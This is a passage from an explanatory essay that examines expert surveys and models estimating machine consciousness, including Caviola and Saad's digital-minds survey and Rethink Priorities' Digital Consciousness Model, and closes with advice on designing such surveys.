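| By 2050? | 50% | 48.8% |
| By 2100? | 65% | 62.6% |

The median and the mean are close for most questions, so the choice of pooling formula matters less here than it often does. But for 2025, a few high answers make the mean nearly double the median.

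The estimates for particular years combine several judgments. The obstacle to digital minds that participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe that would stop anyone from building them. Suppose one participant gives civilisation a 68% chance of surviving to 2100 and, if it survives, gives engineers a 95% chance of building digital minds by then. Another expects no catastrophe and gives engineers a 65% chance. Both would answer about 65%, although they disagree greatly about machine consciousness.

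The 90% for possibility in principle is also ambiguous. Some participants asked whether "possible" meant possible under the laws of nature or merely free of contradiction. Someone who thinks the laws of nature tie consciousness to living tissue could still answer 100% on the second reading. In a commentary on the results, Caviola and Saad disclosed that Saad's own probability is about 60%. Replacing the 90% with 60% and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the median respondent's forecast for 2050 from 50% to 33%.

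### The stipulated scenario

For many of the later questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Without this shared assumption, one participant might have had in mind a brain simulation in 2090 and another a chatbot in 2030, and their answers about what happens next would not have been comparable.

Given this scenario, participants estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans:

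| Number of humans | Median years after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| One thousand | 1 |
| One million | 2 |
| One billion | 5 |
| One trillion | 10 |

These short times partly follow from the assumption that the first digital mind is created by 2040. As one participant noted, if it happens that early, digital minds are presumably easy to make or a side effect of ordinary AI progress, and whatever produced the first will soon produce more. If the first one took until 2150, growth might be much slower.

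A conditional estimate is useful only if it is reported with its condition. If a participant gives the scenario a 35% chance and, within it, gives digital minds a 50% chance of matching a billion humans within five years, the probability of both is only 17.5%. Caviola omitted the condition when summarising the result on the podcast, so a listener could have taken the median of ten years as a forecast for digital minds in general.

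Another difficulty is that participants who had several futures in mind were instructed to focus on the middle one. Some expected either rapid progress very soon or none for decades, so they may consider the middle future unlikely. For the trillion-human threshold, a few participants gave such long times that the mean was almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

### How the mix of people shapes the result

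The overall median for 2040 is 40%, but the groups differ widely. For each group, the last column gives the members' average prediction of their own group's median.

| Group | People | Median for 2040 | Predicted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 35% | 33.2% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |
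| Forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30.4% |

A survey of only digital minds researchers could have produced a median of about 50%, and a survey of only forecasters could have produced 15%. The average of the five group medians is about 41% when weighted by group size and about 36% when each group counts equally. If 18 forecasters and seven digital minds researchers had taken part and the group medians had stayed the same, the average weighted by size would have been 35%.

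These averages only illustrate the effect of composition, because an average of group medians is generally not the median of everyone's answers. For example, if one group answers 10%, 20% and 90% and another answers 30%, 40% and 50%, the group medians of 20% and 40% average 30%, but the median of all six answers is 35%. To find the overall median for a different mix of respondents, an organiser would have to reweight the individual answers.

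There is no obviously correct way to weight the groups. Their sizes depended on who was invited and who agreed to take part, and nobody has shown that digital minds researchers should get two and a half times as much total weight as forecasters. The forecasters' 15% isn't clearly the best estimate either. It comes from seven people, so it could shift a good deal if one or two changed their minds, and skilled forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Forecasters also can't use their skill at predicting AI to establish whether the resulting systems will feel anything.

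### What participants expected of their colleagues

Caviola and Saad used the peer predictions partly to decide how to distribute performance pay. Among groups with a reasonable sample, the AI group made the largest error, predicting a median of 32% when the actual median was 50%. The digital minds researchers also guessed too low, though their error could easily be due to chance.

Caviola and Saad offer several explanations. Participants may have believed they had insights their colleagues lacked, or that colleagues were too cautious. People who expect digital minds soon may keep quiet about it in professional settings, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. The survey may also have attracted people with short timelines, and participants may not have allowed for this when they predicted the answers.

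Dreksler and colleagues' survey allows a rough comparison of the last two explanations in the case of AI researchers. It recruited people who had published at AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 was 25%, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 34% for 2040, close to the 32% that the AI group in Caviola and Saad's survey had predicted for itself. Members of that group may have known their field's opinion fairly well without realising how unusual their fellow participants were. The comparison is loose because the definitions differed and "AI research or policy" is a wider category than conference authors.

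The forecasters erred in the opposite direction, expecting about twice their actual median, so a general tendency for the survey to attract people with short timelines can't explain every group's error. Members of four of the five groups predicted a median between 30% and 33%, although the actual medians in those groups ranged from 15% to 50%. They may have been guessing the opinion of experts in general. If so, the philosophers and scientists were accurate mostly because their group's actual median happened to be near that figure.

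Respondents' accuracy at predicting their colleagues' answers showed little relation to their own other answers. Caviola and Saad tested about 50 correlations and found four significant at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Better predictors did tend to expect faster growth in digital minds' welfare capacity at all four thresholds, which Caviola and Saad think may be a real pattern. But the same people answered all four questions, so the four correlations are not independent evidence. Caviola and Saad caution that good predictors may simply have guessed who else was taking the survey.

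### Sparse expertise

Caviola said on the podcast that few people in the world research digital minds professionally. Even those few are rarely experts in all the relevant fields.

One participant's calculation draws on several fields. If a digital mind needs as much computing power as a human brain, about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, then a trillion of them need 10<sup>27</sup> operations per second, which may well be available when the first one appears. The figure for the brain comes from neuroscience, and the figure for available computing power comes from forecasts about chips and software. Whether that much computing would produce any experience is a question for philosophers and consciousness scientists. Hardly anyone could defend all three steps, so most people have to take some of them on trust.

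Self-selection is also likely, as in the philosophy of religion, because few people would study digital minds if they thought the idea hopeless. An organiser who looks for experts through published work on AI welfare will therefore find mostly people who take the subject seriously, though some write to criticise the idea.

Many participants were also connected to the same online communities. They rated their connection to the communities on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum, websites where people have long debated the dangers of advanced AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The median among the 52 who answered was 7, "strongly connected". David Chalmers and the philosopher Patrick Butlin both commented on the survey while Caviola and Saad were developing it and then took part. This makes them less independent of the organisers than strangers would be, though it is hard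 to avoid when the people best able to spot a bad question are also the best qualified to answer it.

People without all the relevant expertise also borrow estimates. One participant described taking 0.1% as the chance of a digital mind by 2030 from a paper by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. Sebo and Long had chosen 0.1% as a low bound to be generous to sceptics, and wrote that the real chance was "much higher". For 2100, the participant took the probability that anyone would ever create a digital mind and lowered it slightly. This was more deliberate than the anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where people did not choose to rely on the number. Using Sebo and Long's low bound also made the 2030 estimate lower, so borrowing doesn't always inflate the results.

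Other participants relied on existing forecasts of AI progress, and one cited Grace's 2022 survey. Any distortion caused by that survey's wording could therefore carry over into this one. If several participants started from the same forecast, their answers would share its errors.

Others have begun to cite or rely on the survey's estimates. Tony Rost's *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for sentient AI, cites the estimate of 20% by 2030 as a reason for urgency. Caviola said on the podcast that he usually defers to the survey when asked for a personal estimate, because he is a social scientist and not a consciousness expert. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reports that Butlin considers an average expert estimate of around 4.5% for conscious AI today "about right". That figure matches the survey's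 median for 2025. If it comes from the survey, Butlin helped to produce it, and it concerns only systems with human-level welfare capacity. Someone who saw all three sources might count the same 67 people's estimates several times.

### How many independent opinions?

The formula that discounts signatures on an open letter also applies to a survey. Suppose that everyone's estimate has an error of the same typical size *s*, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The variance, or squared typical error, of the average of *n* estimates is then

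*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *s*² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the earlier formula.

With 67 people and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent opinions is 67 ÷ 20.8, or about 3.2. If a typical person's error were 20 percentage points, the average of 67 estimates would typically be off by about 2.4 points if the estimates were independent, and by about 11 points with the correlation.

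The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. Nobody has measured it for this survey, and measuring it would require knowing the right answers. The spread of the answers can't reveal it, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. The wide disagreement among the 67 people therefore doesn't show that they were independent.

Recruiting more people from the same communities would barely help. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the sample to 134 raises the effective number of opinions only from 3.2 to 3.3. By the same formula, recruiting 34 people from each of two communities with unrelated errors would give about 3.1 effective opinions per community, or 6.2 in total. The gain would be smaller in practice because real communities of experts read some of the same papers. Even so, an organiser with a limited budget should spend it on finding people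 who learned about the subject in different places.

### Engagement or selection?

Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, but they point out that this need not make the estimates too high. People who study the arguments may come to think digital minds more likely because the arguments are good. If so, excluding them would remove the best-informed respondents. Caviola and Saad also mention the possibility that respondents' communities are echo chambers that amplify their members' beliefs.

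On the podcast, Caviola cited Dreksler and colleagues' survey as some evidence against selection bias, because AI researchers recruited in a very different way had given similar answers. But the two groups were judging different events. Caviola and Saad's question required human-level welfare capacity and Dreksler and colleagues' did not, so similar numbers suggest that Caviola and Saad's participants were more confident about machine experience. Caviola and Saad's question was also broader because it included brain simulations, though most participants expected a machine-learning system to come first. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the American public and AI researchers gave the same median year, 2050, for an even chance of machine experience. Agreement on that date therefore doesn't show that either group had special knowledge.

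Other evidence is mixed. Will and colleagues describe a study by Hamid Moradi and collaborators in which about half of 553 academics attributed some consciousness to current language models. The academics' belief systems predicted their answers much better than their technical knowledge did, but a single survey can't show whether studying the subject had changed those beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, eight weeks of debate hardly changed the sceptics' views, so engaging with arguments doesn't always raise estimates, at least on that related question.

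As with decision theorists, researchers need to know what people believed before they joined the field to separate the effects of engagement from those of selection. According to Will and colleagues, Cambridge Digital Minds, which Caviola directs, started an online introductory course in May 2026. If such a course had more applicants than places, the organisers could ask every applicant for probabilities, admit some by lottery, and ask everyone again a year later. High estimates at the start would point to selection. If the admitted applicants' estimates then rose more than the others', the course would have caused the difference.

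That still wouldn't show that the higher estimates were justified, since a course in astrology might also increase belief in astrology. The organisers could have computational functionalists write half the readings and biological naturalists the other half, and randomise which half each student reads first. They could also have some students read alone and others discuss the texts in a group. If estimates rose only in groups of enthusiasts, the cause would more likely be social influence than the arguments.

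A repeated survey would help too. Caviola and Saad planned to run theirs every year, but no second wave appears to have been published by December 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel of AI experts every month, and a similar panel on digital minds could recruit graduate students and neuroscientists before they took up the subject. If those who later specialised in digital minds had first given estimates near 50% for 2040, selection would explain most of the specialists' high estimates. If they had started near the forecasters' 15% and raised their estimates as they worked on the subject, Caviola and Saad's reply would look much stronger.

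## The Digital Consciousness Model: asking experts for parts of the answer

Caviola and Saad asked each participant for the whole answer, although hardly anyone is an expert in all the fields it depends on. In January 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines answers to smaller questions. Some experts judged whether language models have particular properties, such as a memory for specific events. Others rated how plausible they found various views of consciousness. Neither group had to say whether a language model is conscious. A computer program combined their answers into a probability of 0.08 that the language models of 2024 were conscious. The model's authors decline to endorse this figure.

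### From indicators to stances

The model builds on the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025), which derives indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories and uses them to inform credences about particular systems. Comșa points out that this method assumes computational functionalism, and that different theories can still imply opposite conclusions about the same system. Rethink Priorities added views on which the right computation isn't enough for consciousness, and a way to combine the different conclusions.

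Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, describe three main layers, from bottom to top:

- The 206 indicators are nearly observable properties, such as being made of carbon-based molecules or being able to solve a certain kind of visual puzzle.
- The 20 features are more general properties, such as biological similarity, intelligence and self-modelling. Indicators provide evidence about features.
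- The 13 stances are views about which features count as evidence of consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory. Others are informal, such as the "person-like" stance, on which a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

The model places 70 subfeatures between the indicators and the features to stop a large group of similar tests from dominating. If a system took 20 tests of grammar and only two of understanding meaning, the grammar tests could outweigh the others, so the model groups each kind under its own subfeature.

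They describe the strength of each link in words. "Support" is how much more common a feature is among conscious systems than among others. "Demandingness" is how rarely non-conscious systems have it. Both have nine grades, which the authors convert into numbers. The positive grades of support, for example, become 1.5 (weak), 3 (moderate), 8 (strong) and 50 (overwhelming).

Suppose a feature is strongly demanding and gives strong support. The odds that a non-conscious system has it are 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. The authors triple the support of strongly demanding features, because they think rare features should count for more, so 8 becomes 24. Multiplying the odds by 24 gives 3 to 1, or 75%, for a conscious system. The likelihood ratio is 75% divided by 11%, or about 6.7. (The program also allows for some uncertainty around these values.)

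| Support | Demandingness | Ratio if the feature is present | Ratio if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | Overwhelming | 45 | 0.1 |
| Weak | Overwhelming | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Strong | Strong | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| Weak | Weak | 1.2 | 0.88 |

The labels can mislead because the adjustment for rare features can make "weak" support count for more than "strong" support, as in the second and third rows.

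Every system starts with a probability of consciousness of 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. On the "biological analogy" stance, biological similarity has the highest grade for both support and demandingness. If a system certainly has this feature, its odds rise to 45 to 5, a probability of 0.90. If it certainly lacks the feature, they fall to 0.1 to 5, a probability of 0.02. On the global workspace stance, biological similarity isn't among the relevant features, so the same discovery wouldn't change the odds. The model thus keeps the views of the biological naturalist and the global workspace theorist separate until the last step, when it averages the results of the 13 stances.

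### What the experts supplied

| Input | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Indicators for the language models of 2024 | 16 experts, six of whom answered every question |
| Indicators for chickens | Two experts |
| Indicators for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | The authors |
| Plausibility of the stances | 13 experts, out of about 30 whom the authors approached |
| The lists of indicators, features and stances | The authors |
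| The strength of each link | The authors, after reviewing the literature and consulting specialists |
| The starting probability of 1/6 | The authors |

The experts therefore described the systems and rated the stances, while the authors decided how much each fact should count. If someone disagrees with the result, the reason may well be how the authors weighted the facts.

For each indicator, the experts gave a credence that the system has it. The Digital Consciousness Model averaged these credences and ran its program on hundreds of randomly generated sets of indicators. An indicator with an average credence of 80% was present in about 80% of the sets.

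It isn't entirely clear which systems the experts had in mind. Shiller and colleagues exclude recent reasoning models, but their examples include GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in 2025. A respondent thinking of Gemini could have answered questions about planning or solving problems in many steps quite differently from one thinking of GPT-4.

For the plausibility ratings, respondents read a description of each stance and then answered the question "how plausible do you find X stance?" on a scale from 0 to 10 (arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*). The authors turned the average ratings into weights. (The username arvomm belongs to Arvo Muñoz Morán, who helped build the model.)

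Plausibility ratings differ from credences. Someone who rates one stance 9 and another 3 gives the first three times the weight, but may think it a hundred times more likely to be right. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post, suggested a logarithmic scale on which people could enter anything from one in a million to 1. Muñoz Morán replied that few respondents had given a zero, so such a scale would have helped less. But 21 of the 163 published ratings are zeros, and seven of the 13 respondents gave at least one zero. Some respondents may have used zero to mean "impossible" and others to mean "less than half a point".

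### The results

The table shows the median probability of consciousness for each system under the stances that gave the lowest and highest results, and then across all 13 stances, weighted by plausibility.

| System | Lowest | Highest | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60 (pure recurrent processing) | 0.96 (biological analogy) | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.20 (higher-order thought) | 0.82 (embodied agency) | 0.49 |
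| Language models of 2024 | 0.02 (biological analogy, field mechanisms) | 0.57 (cognitive complexity) | 0.08 |
| ELIZA | not stated | 0.03 (pure recurrent processing) | 0.006 |

On the "field mechanisms" stance, consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields like those in the brain. On the "embodied agency" stance, it depends on using perception to control a body.

The evidence raised the probability that language models are conscious above 1/6 on four stances: cognitive complexity, the person-like stance, pure recurrent processing (based only on feedback loops) and "simple valence" (based on signs that a system evaluates things as good or bad). It lowered the probability on the other nine, including global workspace theory. Someone can therefore accept that computers could be conscious in principle without giving a high estimate for these systems.

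Chickens scored higher than language models on every stance except cognitive complexity and the person-like stance. Someone who thinks chickens are obviously conscious and chatbots probably are too can't easily base both views on the same stance.

The 0.85 figure for humans looks absurdly low because it leaves out the best evidence people have, their own experience. Shiller and colleagues compare it to what you should believe about a new species if you knew only its indicators. They also concede that their list may be missing some indicators of human consciousness.

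The combined result depends on how much weight each stance gets. Suppose only two stances were worth considering, one that gives 0.02 for language models and one that gives 0.57. Someone who puts 80% of the weight on the lower one would get

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.13

With the weights reversed, the result is 0.46. The starting probability was about 0.17, so one person would conclude that the evidence counts against consciousness and the other that it counts in favour, although they agree on every fact about the system.

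In the actual model, the experts' ratings hardly mattered. Giving all 13 stances equal weight also produced 0.08 for language models. This is probably because averaging cancelled out the experts' disagreements, rather than because the result holds up under any reasonable weights. One respondent rated the "computational analogy" stance, on which consciousness goes with human-like information processing, 10 and the biological analogy 0, while another rated them 0 and 9. Across all 13 respondents, the averages were 5.9 and 5.5. Every stance ended up with between 3% and 11% of the total weight, so the pooled weights were fairly close to equal even though the respondents held strong views.

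### How much depends on the starting point

Shiller and colleagues chose 1/6 partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. In the discussion of the post by arvomm and colleagues, Derek Shiller added that the team would probably have reconsidered it if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had all been implausible. This check is sensible, but many starting points would pass it.

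For this reason the authors put more trust in how much the evidence changes the probability. They express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the final odds divided by the starting odds. The ratio is about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for language models. Taken at face value, a ratio of 0.43 lowers a starting probability of 0.50 to 0.30, and one of 0.01 to about 0.004.

When results are averaged over stances, however, the implied likelihood ratio depends on the starting probability. With equal weight on the two stances from the example, a starting probability of 1/6 leads to 0.02 and 0.57, which average about 0.30, well above the start. With the same evidence, a starting probability of 1/2 leads to 0.09 and 0.87, which average 0.48, slightly below the start. Whether the evidence seems to favour consciousness can therefore depend on the starting probability. The published results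 for humans show a mild version of this effect. Starting from 0.50, the combined result is 0.95, which implies a ratio of about 19 instead of 28.

Shiller and colleagues tried five settings, with average starting probabilities from 0.10 to 0.90. The order of the four systems never changed. Whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability of consciousness changed only for language models on the stance of pure recurrent processing. This is good evidence that their conclusion that the evidence is against consciousness in language models doesn't come from the choice of 1/6, though how strongly the evidence counts against it is much less certain.

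The choice of verbal grades also affects the results. In another test, the authors reduced the nine grades to five by merging "overwhelming" with "strong" and "moderate" with "weak". The results for 11 stances moved in the same directions but often less far. On the global workspace stance, the probability for humans fell from around 0.80 to around 0.40, and for chickens from 0.57 to 0.30. The authors find it reassuring that the directions did not change. But translating the words into numbers differently roughly halved both probabilities, without any new evidence about humans or chickens.

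Humans and ELIZA serve as something like seed questions, since almost everyone agrees on the answers. But every stance gave a result of at least 0.60 for humans and at most 0.03 for ELIZA, so passing this test shows little about which stance is right about a modern language model. The stances do differ on chickens, but so do people who disagree about consciousness, which leaves no agreed answer to test the stances against.

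### Correlated evidence, loaded questions and missing theories

One fault Shiller and colleagues acknowledge in the model is that it treats indicators of the same subfeature as independent evidence, although many reflect the same underlying ability. They compare this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story he doubts by buying a second copy of the same paper. If two indicators each had a likelihood ratio of 3 for consciousness, treating them as independent would raise a probability of 0.17 to 0.64. If one just repeated the other, the probability should rise only to 0.38. The subfeatures limit this double counting but don't remove it.

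The program also counts each feature's contribution separately, so it can't represent a theory on which two features matter only in combination. For example, a global workspace theorist might say that specialised modules and a broadcasting mechanism matter little without each other.

Another simplification makes the results look too certain. In each run, the program makes a separate random draw for each indicator to determine whether it is present. If one underlying doubt makes an expert unsure about ten related abilities, then probably most of them are present or most are absent. Separate draws will usually produce a mixture, so the runs will differ less than they should.

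Some of the indicators also depend on theory. One survey question was whether the system consistently prefers certain activities or states across different contexts. Two experts could observe the same choices by a language model and answer differently because one thinks that only living things can have preferences. They might also disagree on whether the same model with different instructions is still the same system. If people who believe in machine consciousness interpret such questions more generously, the answers already reflect the dispute that the authors wanted to set aside. The authors suggest checking how closely experts' answers on indicators follow their views on machine consciousness, but they have not yet done so.

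The list of stances is also incomplete. It leaves out panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic property of matter), sensorimotor theory, quantum theories and any theory nobody has thought of yet. Averaging the 13 results treats the list as complete. If you gave 30% of the weight to unlisted theories and assumed the evidence was neutral on them, the result for language models would rise from 0.08 to about 0.11.

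People tend not to notice such gaps. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often various problems stop a car from starting. With a full list of causes, people put 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the list, this figure should have risen to 47%, but it rose to only 14%. The survey on stances had no "other" category, because its authors saw no principled way to say how likely an unknown theory is or what it would imply.

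### From the model to The Economist, and a second model

The Economist used an updated version of the model in an article of 20 August 2026 on the search for consciousness inside language models. According to Shiller and colleagues, the article used the same structure and indicators, but with new data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. Its figures could therefore differ from January's because of the data or the calibration, even if AI systems hadn't changed.

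A month later, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presented a related model with five levels instead of the 13 stances. The levels are a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical structure of causes and effects, its self-maintenance as an organism, and its interaction with its environment. In each theory of consciousness, one level is critical. For global workspace theory it is usually computation, for integrated information theory physical causes, and for Seth, a co-author of the paper, the organism.

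This model has 37 indicators. The authors made up the answers to show how the model works, so the results are not estimates. For language models, they used two sets of answers, one from an imaginary optimist and one from an imaginary sceptic. The optimist accepts most of the indicators for behaviour and computation, and almost none for the other three levels. The sceptic accepts only that language models can pass conversational tests.

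| System | Equal weights | 80% on behaviour and computation | 80% on organism and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, optimist | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The optimist's results almost exactly match the combined weight on behaviour and computation, because the optimist is nearly certain that the system qualifies on those two levels and fails on the others. When all levels are weighted equally, the two together have 40% of the weight, and the result is 0.397. When they have 80%, the result is 0.793.

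The sceptic's results stay below 0.01 whatever the weights, so how the evidence is read also matters. Chandaria and colleagues argue that research on the inner workings of language models could narrow this part of the disagreement. For instance, the optimist thinks some models have genuine access to their own internal states, while the sceptic thinks they only have something that resembles it. Experiments can show how a model's reports depend on its internal states, but they may not settle whether this is the kind of access a theory requires.

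Chandaria and colleagues also warn against counting a test as failed when it can't be applied to the system. A measurement that works only on living tissue provides no evidence about a chatbot, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. They add that ratios based on humans may not carry over to machines trained on human writing.

The two models are not independent checks on each other. They share an author, and Chandaria and colleagues derived their likelihood ratios from the Digital Consciousness Model's verbal grades, using a conversion that gives each indicator more weight.

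### Does splitting a question help?

Researchers have tested whether people estimate better when they divide a problem into parts. In 1975 J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon gave 151 people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Half answered directly, and the other half estimated the quantities needed to calculate the answer. The second group was more accurate, especially on questions they knew little about.

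Later results were less encouraging. In 1993, Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin found that splitting a problem into parts improved neither people's estimates nor the calibration of their probability ranges. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong reported on experiments with 280 people and ten problems. Splitting the problem helped when the answer was a very large and uncertain number, but otherwise it often made estimates worse.

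The way a question is divided can also change the answer. In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. In the Digital Consciousness Model, the weights always add up to 100%, so the total can't grow like this. But a view can still gain influence by appearing on the list twice, as recurrent processing does.

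The questions in these experiments had correct answers, and splitting them into parts worked best when people knew more about the parts than about the whole. The indicators in the Digital Consciousness Model often meet that condition. An engineer who has no idea whether a language model is conscious may know whether it contains feedback loops. This helps where expertise is sparse, because each person can answer the questions they understand.

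Rating the plausibility of a stance, however, means deciding questions such as whether consciousness depends on biology. That is about as hard as deciding whether a computer could be conscious, and for many people it is nearly the same question. So the objection that the method moves the disagreement into the weights is largely correct as a criticism of the combined figure.

Grilo pressed this point with an example about gravity. Suppose you asked seven-year-olds whether the force between two objects varies with distance to the power of −2 (the right answer), −20 or −200. If 60% chose the first and 20% chose each of the others, the average would be −45.2, which is nonsense. An average of probabilities between 0.02 and 0.57 can't be so badly wrong, because it must lie within that range. But Grilo is right that a weighted average can make ignorance look like an estimate. He would rather do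 more research to reduce the disagreement between stances than act on a consensus figure. Shiller replied that his team had not pushed their own favourite stances because they wanted a compromise that people with very different views could accept.

An expert who gives only an overall probability, such as 20%, has also weighed theories against each other, perhaps without noticing, and nobody else can see how. When experts answer the parts separately, readers can tell what kind of disagreement they have. If two experts disagree about whether a system has feedback loops, someone can examine the system, but further tests of it won't resolve a disagreement about how much biology matters.

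This makes the results for each stance more useful than the combined 0.08. Separate results for each expert would also help, because they would reflect the views of both the person who rated the biological analogy 9 and the one who rated it 0. The program and all 13 respondents' ratings are public, so anyone could calculate 13 combined probabilities and show how far apart they are.

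## How to design an interpretable expert survey on machine consciousness

The ratings behind the Digital Consciousness Model are public, so a reader can often trace a disagreement to its source. An organiser who asked experts directly about a machine could make their answers almost as easy to trace. Most of the steps are simple, such as publishing a list of whom to invite, asking narrower questions and including a few animals for comparison. These steps can't make experts right about consciousness, but they can make an answer such as "10%" less ambiguous.

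### Whom to invite

A sampling frame is the list from which an organiser draws respondents. It could contain everyone who has published at least two papers in certain journals in the past five years. If the organiser publishes the rule for inclusion before sending any invitations, critics can see whom it leaves out, and nobody can fill the sample with acquaintances. A rule based on papers about consciousness would miss people who think the subject is hopeless. The frame should therefore include people in neighbouring fields, such as neuroscientists who study vision or anaesthesia and engineers who build language models but never write about consciousness.

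The organiser then divides the frame into strata, or groups by field, and fixes the size of each in advance, for example 150 consciousness scientists, 150 philosophers of mind, 150 AI researchers and 150 researchers on animal minds. It is better to sort people by their publications than by self-chosen labels. Fixed sizes stop the group that is easiest to recruit from dominating the result, but they don't indicate how much weight each field deserves, so the organiser should publish results for every stratum. Dreksler and colleagues asked whose expertise matters for identifying subjective experience in AI. AI researchers and the public both put technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers at the top. This is a reason to include those fields, though it isn't evidence that their members know the answer.

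Reweighting responses by field and gender can't correct for people who skip the survey because of their views. In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a more direct remedy, which is to pick a random sample of nonrespondents and try much harder to reach them.

Suppose a stratum has 400 people, of whom 120 answer, and the average probability they give that a language model is conscious is 40%. If nothing is known about the other 280, the average for the whole stratum could be anywhere from 12% to 82%. The organiser picks 60 of the 280 at random, phones them and offers to pay for two minutes of their time. 45 of them answer, with an average of 20%. If the other 15 resemble those 45, the stratum's average is about 26%. Whatever those 15 would have said, it is between about 23% and 40%, apart from chance variation in who was picked. The phone call has to be short,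 so it can check only one or two questions.

### What to ask about

Questions about "AI systems" or "machines" are too broad to interpret. Each question should concern one system at one date, such as a particular version of a language model as the public could use it on 1 March 2027. It should also specify whether the candidate for consciousness is the model as a whole or a single conversation, and whether faint experience counts as consciousness. However, answers to such specific questions go out of date quickly and don't cover other systems.

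The definition of consciousness needs care too. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that a system with subjective experience perceives and feels things "from a single point of view", and gave examples. This is easy to understand, but "single" may exclude possibilities that a theorist wants to leave open. Schwitzgebel lists ten features, including unity, that a reasonable theorist could consider essential to consciousness, and argues that introspection and conceptual analysis can't show which of them are essential. Someone who suspects that a language model has scattered, disconnected experiences wouldn't know whether these met the definition. Defining consciousness by examples alone is safer. Some philosophers think that even humans have no experience of the kind that others describe, and they need space to say so.

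Respondents also need non-numerical options, such as "never" for questions about dates. Dreksler and colleagues' survey didn't offer "never" to people who had to name the year by which conscious AI would be 90% likely. In a separate question, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and the mean was 29%. Anyone who puts that chance above 10% can't truthfully name a year for 90%, and up to half of the researchers may have been in that position. Researchers asked for a year gave a median of 2100, while those asked about 2100 directly gave a median probability of only 70%. The missing option may have done little harm to the overall forecasts, since the two formats didn't differ significantly once Dreksler and colleagues had fitted a curve to each person's answers. But "never" is easy to add, and a follow-up question should separate "impossible"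 from "possible, but nobody will build it".

The "no fact of the matter" option is for respondents who think that consciousness has borderline cases and that the system may be one. They may be unsure about this, so the survey could let respondents divide 100 points among "conscious", "not conscious" and "no fact of the matter".

The "cannot judge" option is for people who have no estimate, many of whom would probably write 50% without it. It also gives busy respondents an easy way to avoid a hard question, so the organiser should ask for a reason and publish how many people chose the option.

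### When 50% means "don't know"

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, trace many answers of 50% to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to express uncertainty without having a number in mind. Such answers can badly distort a survey's average. If 70 experts give a system a 10% chance of being conscious on average, and another 30 write 50% because they have no idea, the overall mean is 22%, more than double the average among the 70 who had an estimate.

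In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 people estimated their chances of living or dying within ten years, then said whether their answer was a good estimate or meant they didn't know. They were more likely to say they didn't know if they had answered 50% than if they had given another number. The answers people gave when they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, so they seem to have been right to trust those answers less.

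Hudomiet, Kézdi and Willis (2011), in *Stock Market Crash and Expectations of American Households*, analysed a survey in which older Americans estimated the chance that shares would be worth more in a year. The answers had a large spike at 50%. Interviewers asked people who gave that answer whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were "just unsure". The spike disappeared when the researchers removed those who were unsure.

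In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Fabian Gouret (2015) detected uninformative answers without relying on people's own explanations. Americans in the survey first gave the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment might be worth in a year. Someone whose lowest amount is $600 should be nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than $500. If the same person gives this a 50% chance, that answer doesn't reflect the range they just gave. By this test, at least 65% of the 50% answers were uninformative. But these made up at most 70% of all the uninformative answers that Gouret identified, so other round numbers can be uninformative too.

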